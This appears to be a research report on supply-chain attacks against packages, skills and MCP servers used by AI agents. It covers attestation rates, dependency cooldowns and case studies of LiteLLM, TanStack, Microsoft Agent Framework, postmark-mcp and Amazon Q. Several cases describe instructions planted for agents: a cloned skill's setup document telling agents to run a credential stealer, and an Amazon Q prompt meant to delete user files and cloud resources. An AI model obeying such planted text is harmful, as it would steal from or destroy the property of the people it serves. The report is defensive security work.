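PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024 (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). Projects that use trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub Action produce them by default (Sigstore). PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation and more than 20% came through trusted publishing.

Two studies counted packages instead of uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest release of packages on four registries. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024.

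| What the study counted | Share with attestations |
|---|---|
| Files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% |

These figures are compatible because registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, and these lower the share in the second row. Only 13.7% of the random candidates in one of Santos-Grueiro's samples had enough releases to qualify. An organisation whose agents depend mostly on popular, active packages can expect attestations for perhaps half of its npm dependencies, far more than the 6% in the example from npm's manual.

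Solarin and colleagues also measured how often an outsider can rebuild a package and get the published content. Their automated pipeline attempted this for 34,005 packages and ignored harmless differences such as timestamps. For npm packages without attestations, it completed 50.9% of the rebuilds, and 52.9% of those matched, so about 27% of attempts succeeded. The equivalent figure for PyPI was about 32%. Most of the mismatches they analysed came from ordinary causes, such as a newer build tool. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering at present.

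### How often anyone verifies them

Upload figures do not show whether users read the attestations. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, measured whether AI coding assistants do. Shan made modified copies of each of six research software projects. Some copies had a valid signature, attestation, bill of materials or statement of official channels, some had a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer, and one had none of these. Shan then gave an assistant a copy to install.

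In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened such evidence before installing in only 9 (0.5%). None ran a command to verify it, so they could not tell a forged signature from a genuine one. In a smaller set of trials with frontier models, the most capable model, which cost about a dollar per trial, verified nothing either. Asking for approval before each command did not help. The assistants installed from a local copy of the source, so the result may not apply exactly to packages from a registry. Still, it is a strong reason to build verification into the harness or the installer instead of relying on the model to do it.

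The package manager pnpm has offered one such automatic check since November 2025. Its optional policy refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the policy blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older version.

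Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The policy would have flagged 17 of the releases. It could not flag the other 24 because their packages had never had attestations to lose. The attackers had enough access to get 15 of the 17 past the policy by adding their own evidence.

A rule that requires exactly the same signing identity as before, including the Git branch or tag, would have raised at least one alarm for 75.8% of the packages with two or more signed releases. Many projects sign each release from a new tag, which changes the identity. Ignoring branches and tags reduced the share to 13.9%, but that rule would have accepted the Red Hat releases, which came from temporary branches of the right repository. Santos-Grueiro suggests accepting any tag but still checking branch names for projects that sign from maintenance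 branches.

### Malicious skills in public registries

Scanner flags greatly overstate how many skills are malicious. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went beyond flagging skills and confirmed each case. In January 2026 they collected every skill they could find on two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the text and scripts for suspicious patterns and ran the skills that matched in a sandbox with fake credentials. Two researchers then independently reviewed every skill that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox.

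| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously in the sandbox | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by both reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

Most of the 605 skills that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious were legitimate security tools, such as credential managers. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills after Liu and colleagues reported them.

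The 0.16% is a lower bound because each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds and nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. Liu and colleagues re-examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that share holds for the rest, there were about 80 more. Another 93.2% of the re-examined skills contained triggers that had not fired during the run, and the study does not count these as malicious.

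The percentage also depends heavily on a few attackers. One actor published 54.1% of the confirmed skills, and without that actor the share would have been about 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar concentration among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills: 86.3% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. A registry can be much more dangerous during a campaign than on average over the year, which probably helps explain a far higher figure from the security company Bitdefender, quoted by Unit 42. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

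The MalSkills scan described earlier gives a somewhat higher share, 0.27% (400 of 150,108 skills). Neither figure is a base rate for updates.

### Cloned skills that turned malicious later

A skill can also become malicious after people start installing it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel. On 2 July 2026, an attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still clean. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document that told agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. The skills kept their names and install counts, and were already trending on the registry that day.

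The main skill files described ordinary tasks and referred the agent to the setup document only when it had to install Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main file would have missed the malicious command. From 11 July, a hash of the whole folder would no longer have matched one recorded on 5 July.

By 2 August, the family's displayed installs exceeded 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of users, because the registry counts repeated installations and the total combines several skills that refer to one another. The number of victims is unknown. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour, but gives no total from which to calculate a rate.

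Even a folder hash can miss a delayed attack. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company SafeDep in which a skill's script names a Python package without a version, so uv installs the current release each time the script runs. An attacker can publish a malicious release months after the skill is reviewed, without changing any file in the skill. Pinning the script's dependencies prevents this attack and takes almost no effort.

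### The number of MCP tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts MCP servers but does not count the malicious ones separately. Stein searched GitHub for repositories with at least one star that mentioned "mcp server", added servers from the Smithery registry, and used a language model to remove entries that were not working servers. This left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count does not include private servers.

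An average server therefore has about nine tool definitions to pin. Download data existed for only 3,854 servers. Servers from established companies such as Stripe and GitHub accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so an organisation could cover much of its use with a fairly short list of approved publishers. Stein recorded each server only once, so the data can't show how often legitimate servers change their definitions. An organisation would need to know this to predict how many false alarms pinning would cause.

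### Waiting before adopting a release

An organisation can avoid many malicious releases by refusing any that are only a few days old. Developers call this a dependency cooldown. In uv and pip, a three-day wait takes one setting:

```
# uv, in a project's pyproject.toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P3D"

# pip, in pip.conf
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

PyPI recommends setting the wait for the whole machine, so that it applies to every installation. It would then cover packages a coding agent installs, unless the agent overrides the setting. pip 26.0 accepted only fixed dates, and PyPI announced relative periods like the one above for version 26.1.

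There is good evidence for short waits before installing new releases, because registries usually remove malicious ones within hours. The malicious LiteLLM releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, and those of telnyx, another Python package attacked that month, for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. pnpm's policy flagged all five releases that a one-day wait would have let through, although Santos-Grueiro had to infer that these five lacked attestations.

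These numbers leave out undiscovered attacks, and a backdoor that stays hidden for months would pass any practical waiting period. Waiting also works only where someone examines new releases quickly. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones also published two packages on PyPI, and researchers found one in under two hours and the other within an hour. But the malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, so a user who waited seven days would still have installed them.

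Waiting delays security fixes. PyPI acknowledges this and advises using a vulnerability scanner as well. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose dependency updates automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default, and pip and uv users can override it for a single installation. These exceptions help only if somebody has labelled the release as a security fix. For an organisation that follows security advisories, delaying all other updates by a few days seems a minor drawback.

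The other objection is that people who wait depend on others to install new releases first. Brockmeier (2026) reports that the practice is spreading but that critics regard it as free-riding. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns shift the burden to everyone else. It suggests separating publication from distribution, so that a registry holds each release in a queue before anyone receives it.

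The objection has some merit. Thirteen reports from users helped PyPI act on LiteLLM, and if everyone had waited three days, those reports might have come three days later. But researchers who scan new uploads can find malware before it harms anyone, and such researchers caught the Paperclip attacker's packages. Universal waiting would therefore delay detection most for attacks that scanners miss. A queue at the registry would give scanners the same extra time and protect people who never change a setting, but it would need its own exception for urgent fixes.

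### What projects and organisations do in practice

There is little public evidence on what organisations running agents inventory, pin or log. The closest substitute comes from open-source projects. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 1,462 active repositories with a valid Dependabot configuration among the 10,000 most popular on GitHub. Of these, 135 (9%) had set a cooldown, or waiting period, by the end of April 2026, ten months after the feature became generally available.

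Most of the 135 projects chose a single delay for all updates, usually seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could determine one, often because a configuration checker had issued a warning. No project had dropped the delay entirely by the end of the study. These results suggest that a delay is tolerable once somebody sets it up, and that a warning from a tool can be enough to prompt people to do so. However, these were popular projects that already used Dependabot, so they were probably more careful than average.

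Some protections had no effect. One repository wrote `default` instead of `default-days`, so Dependabot applied no delay. In pnpm, a project can exempt releases above a certain age from the policy that checks for weaker evidence. Of 588 repositories that set both this age limit and a waiting period, 157 set the limit no longer than the wait, so releases were already exempt by the time they were old enough to install.

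According to Adventures in Nodeland, a JavaScript newsletter, OpenAI found that one exposure to a malicious package came from its own build configuration, which used a movable version label instead of a fixed commit and set no minimum age for new packages.

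## How real compromises were discovered

Incident reports record which signal people acted on and which earlier ones they missed. Four of the five incidents compared here affected components made for AI agents or their developers: the LiteLLM package, Microsoft Agent Framework, the MCP server postmark-mcp and Amazon's coding assistant Q. The fifth began at TanStack, which makes packages for web applications, and spread to AI packages within hours. In at least four of the five, the first warning came from outside the affected project.

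### LiteLLM: a bug in the malware

LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the attack began with Trivy, a compromised security scanner that the project ran in its build system, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload release 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and release 1.82.8 at 10:52. Installers accepted both releases, and every hash matched, including those in the package's own manifest.

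FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) gives a first-hand account of how the malicious LiteLLM release was discovered. An MCP plugin in an engineer's Cursor code editor depended indirectly on LiteLLM and pulled in release 1.82.8. The release contained a malicious file that runs whenever Python starts. The file launched another Python process, which ran the file again, and this repeated until the machine crashed, which the attackers had not intended. The engineer used Claude Code to look for the cause, and FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI.

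FutureSearch also found that the project's GitHub repository had no tag or release for version 1.82.8. Anyone could have seen this at 10:52, and anyone who opened the package could also have seen the new start-up file. A program that compared each new release with the project's tags could have raised an alarm more than an hour before the first report.

Release 1.82.7 contained no start-up file and caused no crashes. FutureSearch left it out of its first announcement and added it at 12:30, almost two hours after the upload. The theft might have continued for much longer if the attackers had stopped after that release or had tested the next one properly.

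PyPI received the first report about the LiteLLM releases 1 hour and 19 minutes after their upload and quarantined them 1 hour and 12 minutes later. If PyPI measured from 10:39, the report arrived at 11:58 and the quarantine began at about 13:10. LiteLLM's maintainers write that the releases were live for about 40 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a first report after 79 minutes. Their advice to users is more cautious and covers installations up to 16:00 UTC.

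About half of the exposure therefore came after somebody had reported the problem. The same was true of telnyx, the other package attacked that month. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the quarantine took another 1 hour and 57 minutes. PyPI's system quarantined telnyx automatically, because reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight, but this was no faster. After a credible public report, an organisation can block a release on its own machines without waiting for the registry.

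A team should not wait for the project to confirm a reported compromise. At 13:03 the owner's account closed the public GitHub issue about LiteLLM as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the maintainer's account as well, so the closed issue did not mean that the report was false.

The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with its dependencies, because the image pins those dependencies. After the attack, the maintainers compared earlier PyPI releases with the corresponding commits in the repository, and all 20 releases they list matched. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious releases without raising a false alarm on these 20. With so few releases, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%, and an outsider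 who does not know how the maintainers build the package might see more mismatches.

### TanStack: valid attestations and two failed builds

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attack began eight hours before any malicious package appeared. At about 10:49 UTC on 11 May 2026, a stranger proposed a change to one of TanStack's repositories. A workflow that measured the size of proposed changes ran the stranger's code, and at 11:29 it saved an altered copy of the project's package cache. Two minutes later the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it. At 19:15 a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. That workflow loaded the altered cache, and the malicious code in it took the workflow's identity token and published malicious packages to npm.

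The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two for each, in about six minutes. The versions' attestations named the right builder, repository, workflow and branch. According to Endor Labs, TanStack also required two-factor authentication for every maintainer and used trusted publishing. None of this blocked the releases, because the attacker was working inside the genuine build.

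The contents of the packages did look wrong. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a clean and a malicious release of one package:

| | Clean release | Malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 0.87 MB | 3.21 MB |
| Large file outside the folders meant for publication | No | Yes, 2.3 MB |
| Optional dependency fetched from a Git commit | No | Yes |
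| Publisher | TanStack's release workflow | TanStack's release workflow |

A large increase in a package's size is weak evidence of compromise, since a new feature can also cause one. The misplaced file is stronger evidence because the package's configuration named two folders for publication and the file was in neither, so the normal build should not have included it. The new dependency was less obviously suspicious because its address contained the name of TanStack's own repository, although the commit came from the attacker's copy. GitHub stores the commits of a repository and its copies together, so a commit from a copy can be reached under the original's name.

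The attacker had also entered "claude" as the author of an earlier malicious commit, with an email address that did not belong to Anthropic. Git accepts any author name, and reviewers would have little reason to question this one in a project where coding agents commit every day.

#### From publication to response

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:20:39 | npm receives the first malicious versions |
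| 19:20:47 | The first release run ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | npm receives the second set |
| 19:26:20 | The second release run ends in failure |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher opens a public issue that lists 14 of the 42 packages |
| About 20:00 | A maintainer replies and the response begins |
| About 20:30 | The maintainers ask npm to remove the packages |
| About 21:00 | A scan of all 295 TanStack packages confirms the full list |
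| 21:30 | The maintainers identify the poisoned cache as the way in |

According to TanStack's summary, the attack was discovered within 20 minutes, and InfoQ (2026) gives roughly the same figure. TanStack's timeline suggests 24 to 30 minutes, depending on which set of releases one counts from. The summary names Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity as the finder, but the timeline names a researcher with the username carlini. TanStack published the first version of this account on the day of the attack, so some rounding and confusion are understandable.

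Socket, another security company, says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes of publication, according to Appwrite. Even if this vendor's claim about its own product is accurate, the alert did not reach the maintainers for about half an hour. Tanner Linsley, who leads TanStack, received a call from Socket just after the response had begun.

The packages also remained available despite quick detection. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only mark most of the malicious versions as deprecated. Installers warn about deprecated versions but still install them. TanStack writes that waiting for npm's staff to remove the files adds hours of exposure. Detection time alone therefore understates how long users of such packages are at risk.

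#### Releases from failed runs

The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its publishing step and both runs failed. The new versions still appeared on npm because the malicious code had contacted the registry directly. Nobody was watching for new releases from failed runs. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, and according to SLSA, the standard tools for checking attestations do not check whether the run succeeded.

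An automated check could have compared the registry's list of new versions with the outcome of each run and sent an alert when they didn't match. The first run failed eight seconds after npm received the first versions, so the alert could have gone out before 19:21, about 29 minutes before the public issue. The second set of versions arrived more than five minutes after that failure. A program that suspended publishing at the first mismatch might have blocked the second set, but a person would have had to react very quickly to do so.

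The same comparison also exposes releases that no workflow run produced. Three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for long-running workflows, appeared on PyPI on 19 May 2026. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* reports that no publishing workflow had run that day, that the repository had no matching tags, and that the code had last changed 25 days earlier. The attacker had uploaded the packages with a stolen token. The package's page still linked to Microsoft's genuine repository, which would have reassured a user who followed the link. LiteLLM's malicious releases would also have failed this comparison.

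For projects that always publish through a hosted workflow, it seems well worth automating a check that each release has a successful run. This check cannot cover projects whose maintainers upload by hand, and it would have missed a more careful attack on TanStack. TanStack's maintainers list the broken tests among the things they "got lucky on", since an attacker whose code passed the tests could have used the normal publishing step and stayed undetected for hours longer.

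#### The dispute over Build Level 3

Kurmi wrote on the day of the attack that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, and trade press articles repeated the claim, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The SLSA project agrees that the attestations were cryptographically valid but says the builds did not meet Level 3. TanStack's release builds shared a cache with untrusted code and exposed the workflow's identity token, both of which Level 3 forbids.

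SLSA is right on this point, because it defines the levels and TanStack's own account confirms both the shared cache and the stolen token. But the SLSA project has an interest in defending Level 3. Its claim that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack is deduced from the requirements and was not tested, because no such platform faced this attack.

The error is easy to make because the attestation does not include a level. The attestation Kurmi reproduces lists the repository, workflow, branch, builder and run. A user has to find out separately how well that builder isolates its builds, and the phrase "valid Level 3 attestation" in a news report or on a product page is not enough to establish this.

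The signature was valid and the fields contained the expected values, so the builds' level made no difference to anyone installing the packages that evening. It does affect what maintainers should do next. If the builds had really met Level 3, the attack would have been evidence that isolation does not work. Since they met only Level 2, isolating release builds from the shared cache remains a sensible repair.

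#### The AI packages in the same campaign

The malware spread by itself. It stole publishing credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages. More than 170 packages were eventually involved, by SLSA's count. Kurmi's list includes many that developers use to build agents:

- Mistral AI's client libraries for JavaScript and Python, with variants for Microsoft's and Google's clouds
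- guardrails-ai, a Python package for checking what a model produces
- dozens of packages from UiPath, an automation company, including its agent development kits
- packages for MCP servers, such as cmux-agent-mcp and nextmove-mcp

The malware also changed the agent's configuration. It installed hooks in Claude Code and the editor VS Code that survived a restart, so a developer who removed only the infected package could still have malicious commands running. A check of installed packages would miss these hooks, but comparing the agent's configuration files with recorded hashes would reveal them if the comparison ran somewhere the malware could not reach.

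StepSecurity later installed one of the infected packages, a client for the OpenSearch database, under a network monitor, which recorded four outgoing connections. Two went to the npm registry, as expected during an installation. One went to an unfamiliar address, which a list of permitted destinations would have blocked. The same list would probably have allowed the fourth, to GitHub's API, because many builds have legitimate reasons to contact it.

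### Microsoft Agent Framework: gone within an hour

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source framework for building agents and coordinating their work. On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious releases of its main Python package, version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08. PyPI no longer offered either release by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). The releases stole credentials, mainly those for Microsoft's cloud services.

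Several differences from earlier releases were visible without reading any code:

- The repository had no tag for version 1.26.1.
- The project normally publishes a wheel together with a source archive, but this release had only a wheel.
- The project normally updates a companion package, agent-framework-core, to the same version. This time the companion stayed at 1.26.0.

Version 1.26.0, published five days earlier, had followed the usual pattern. A program that checked for the pattern could have flagged 1.26.1 as soon as it appeared. How often it would flag harmless releases depends on how consistently a project follows its own pattern, and nobody measured that for this project.

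The clearest sign inside the packages was a new start-up file, which ran the malicious code even if no program used the framework. LiteLLM 1.82.8 had the same mechanism. Start-up files also have legitimate uses. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) mentions setting the folders where Python looks for modules. A sensible rule would hold back an established package that suddenly adds a start-up file, but not packages that have always had one.

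In the second release, partly to disguise the attack, the attacker restored a file altered in 1.26.1 to its clean state and moved the trigger into two new files with different names. Read warns that a search for the first release's file names would miss the second. A rule against any new start-up file would have caught both releases. Lists of known malicious files help find infected machines after an attack, but here the first list was out of date after 33 minutes.

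*Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026) collected reports that eight security companies had published the day before. So many firms now scan new uploads that a popular package is unlikely to carry an obvious credential stealer for long.

Luck also limited the damage. The malicious code sent stolen data to a free public service that stores only a limited number of requests. Read confirmed that the service had captured at most 50, though even one could contain working keys to a company's cloud account. At the package's normal rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, it would have been downloaded roughly 220 times in the 55 minutes between the first upload and the removal.

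#### Microsoft's account and the missing root cause

Microsoft gave its own account eight days later. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, confirms that someone uploaded both versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was in the packages but not in the repository. Other packages in the framework were unaffected. Taylor does not explain how the attacker got permission to publish. Microsoft had closed the repository as a precaution and, by 1 December, had not announced when it would reopen.

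The missing tag and source archive suggest a direct upload with stolen credentials, as in the durabletask attack six months earlier. Read found no link between the two incidents and says the root cause is unconfirmed. Other projects cannot yet learn much from this part of the case, because a fault in the release process would need a different fix from a stolen token. Closing the repository prevented outsiders from comparing the published packages with their tagged source.

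Taylor lists three ways users could have received the malicious releases: installing or upgrading the package without pinning it, building software without a pin or lockfile, or merging an automated update. Automated updates can affect even teams with lockfiles. If a bot proposes the next version within minutes and somebody approves it without reading it, the lockfile will soon contain the malicious version. Delaying such proposals by one day would have been enough to prevent this here.

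To find affected machines, Taylor advises searching lockfiles, build logs, container images, internal mirrors and installer caches, since removal from PyPI does not delete copies already downloaded. Anyone who finds either version should treat the whole machine as compromised. Replacing the passwords stored on it is not enough, because the code also requested new credentials from the cloud platform, according to SafeDep, quoted by The Hacker News. Taylor therefore recommends reviewing cloud and build logs from 17 November onward for unfamiliar activity. A prompt provenance log would help little, because the theft did not involve a model.

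### postmark-mcp: one extra recipient

The postmark-mcp server let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Someone unconnected with Postmark had copied the company's public code and published it on npm. According to Koi Security, which reported the case on 25 September 2025, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address.

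The agent's side of the exchange looked normal. A prompt provenance log would have recorded that the model called the tool to send a message to one recipient, the tool reported success, and the recipient received the message. The change was in the server's code, so the hash of the tool's definition would still have matched, as with the updates Kan and colleagues later built for their experiments.

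A host rule about network destinations would also have missed it, because the server had to contact Postmark to send any mail and the extra recipient travelled inside the same request. An organisation could have compared the recipients in the agent's logged calls with Postmark's mail records, which list the addresses it delivered to, and found one extra address every time.

Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the change out. Users whose launch command named no version would have received 1.0.16 at the next launch. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have had only one new line to read. Comparing the package with Postmark's own repository would also have exposed the line.

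Koi's scanner flagged the new version because it behaved differently from earlier ones. The publisher then deleted the package from npm, but copies already on users' machines kept forwarding mail. The public report came eight days after the release, so someone who waited seven days before installing new versions would have installed this one just before the warning.

### Amazon Q: a prompt hidden in an extension

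In July 2025, an attacker inserted a malicious prompt into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The extension had nearly a million installations. The attacker exploited an access token with excessive permissions in the project's build configuration to commit code to the public repository, and Amazon's release process included that code in version 1.84.0, published on 17 July. The code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

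Users received the extension from the real publisher through the official marketplace, so checking its origin would not have helped. Amazon said in its security bulletin of 23 July, six days after the release, that outside researchers had reported the change. The attacker had meanwhile described it to the news site 404 Media, which published the story the same day. Amazon withdrew the version and issued a clean one, 1.85.0.

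According to Amazon, the malicious code contained a syntax error and did not run successfully. This protected users, but it also meant that the prompt never reached a model, so a prompt provenance log could not have recorded it. If the code had worked, a log covering the command-line agent could have shown an instruction that no user had typed and whose hash was not on any approved list. A log of only the extension's own conversations might have missed the instruction, because the command-line agent is a separate program.

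Pinning the extension to the previous version would have worked here too, but VS Code updates extensions automatically by default, so most users would have had to change a setting first. Amazon's best opportunity came earlier, when a commit from an unknown person entered the repository. A rule that two trusted people must approve each change would have given somebody a chance to read the commit, provided the stolen access could not bypass the rule.

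### Incidents and signals compared

| | LiteLLM | TanStack | Agent Framework | postmark-mcp | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching source tag | Yes | Not reported | Yes, for 1.26.1 | Not reported | Not reported |
| No successful publishing run | Yes | Yes | Probably | Not reported | No |
| Suspicious new file in the release | Yes, in 1.82.8 | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Unfamiliar network destination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, the code failed |
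| Visible malfunction | Crashed machine | Failed tests | Not reported | No | Not reported |
| Change visible in a prompt log | No | No | No | No | Only if the code had worked |
| Kept out by an exact pin to an older version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the warning | A user | Outside researchers | Security companies | A security company | Outside researchers |
| Time from release to warning | 1 hour 19 minutes | 20 to 30 minutes | Under 1 hour | 8 days | 6 days |

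The row on pinning overstates how well it works, because a pin blocks every later version, whether harmless or malicious. In these incidents, moving the pin safely to a newer version required one of the other signals or an outside warning.

The three package attacks were discovered within about an hour and twenty minutes, while the altered mail server and the hidden prompt took about a week. Two slow cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both date from 2025, before the package attacks in 2026. A plausible reason for the difference is that security companies scan new uploads to the large registries for stolen credentials and suspicious start-up code, and the package attacks had plenty of both. The extra mail recipient and the English sentence in the two slower cases look much more like ordinary content.

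Prompt logs do badly in the table partly because of the choice of incidents. In four of the five, the harm came from code that did not depend on the model's behavior. None involved a server's operator changing a tool description, which is where such a log should be most useful. The table also does not measure how often any of these signals appears in harmless releases, because the investigators already knew a release was malicious when they listed its oddities and had no reason to list harmless releases that looked just as odd.

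### The compromises nobody found

These incidents are a biased sample, because only discovered attacks have incident reports. If attackers compromise ten components, and people discover five within three hours but never discover the others, every published detection time will be under three hours even though half of the attacks are still running. The detection times in the table therefore apply only to attacks that people discovered.

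The attackers' mistakes make the bias worse. A bug in LiteLLM 1.82.8 crashed a machine, and the code planted at TanStack broke the tests and reused a published script that researchers recognised. More careful attackers would have left fewer signs. For example, LiteLLM 1.82.7 stole credentials without crashing anything, and was discovered only because 1.82.8 had already drawn attention to the package.

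Many of the reports also come from security companies, which have good reason to publicise attacks that their own products detected and little reason to describe those they missed. Socket's six-minute figure for TanStack, for example, describes a detection by its own product. Maintainers may be tempted to make the exposure look short, although some are candid, as TanStack was in listing its own failures.

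An organisation can depend less on chance discoveries if it keeps copies or hashes of the packages, tool definitions and configuration files it uses. When researchers publish a new sign of compromise, it can then check the ones it used in earlier months. LiteLLM's maintainers did this for their own releases after the attack and found no older compromise. If the operator of a hosted server changed its code and later changed it back, users have no copy of the changed version to check.
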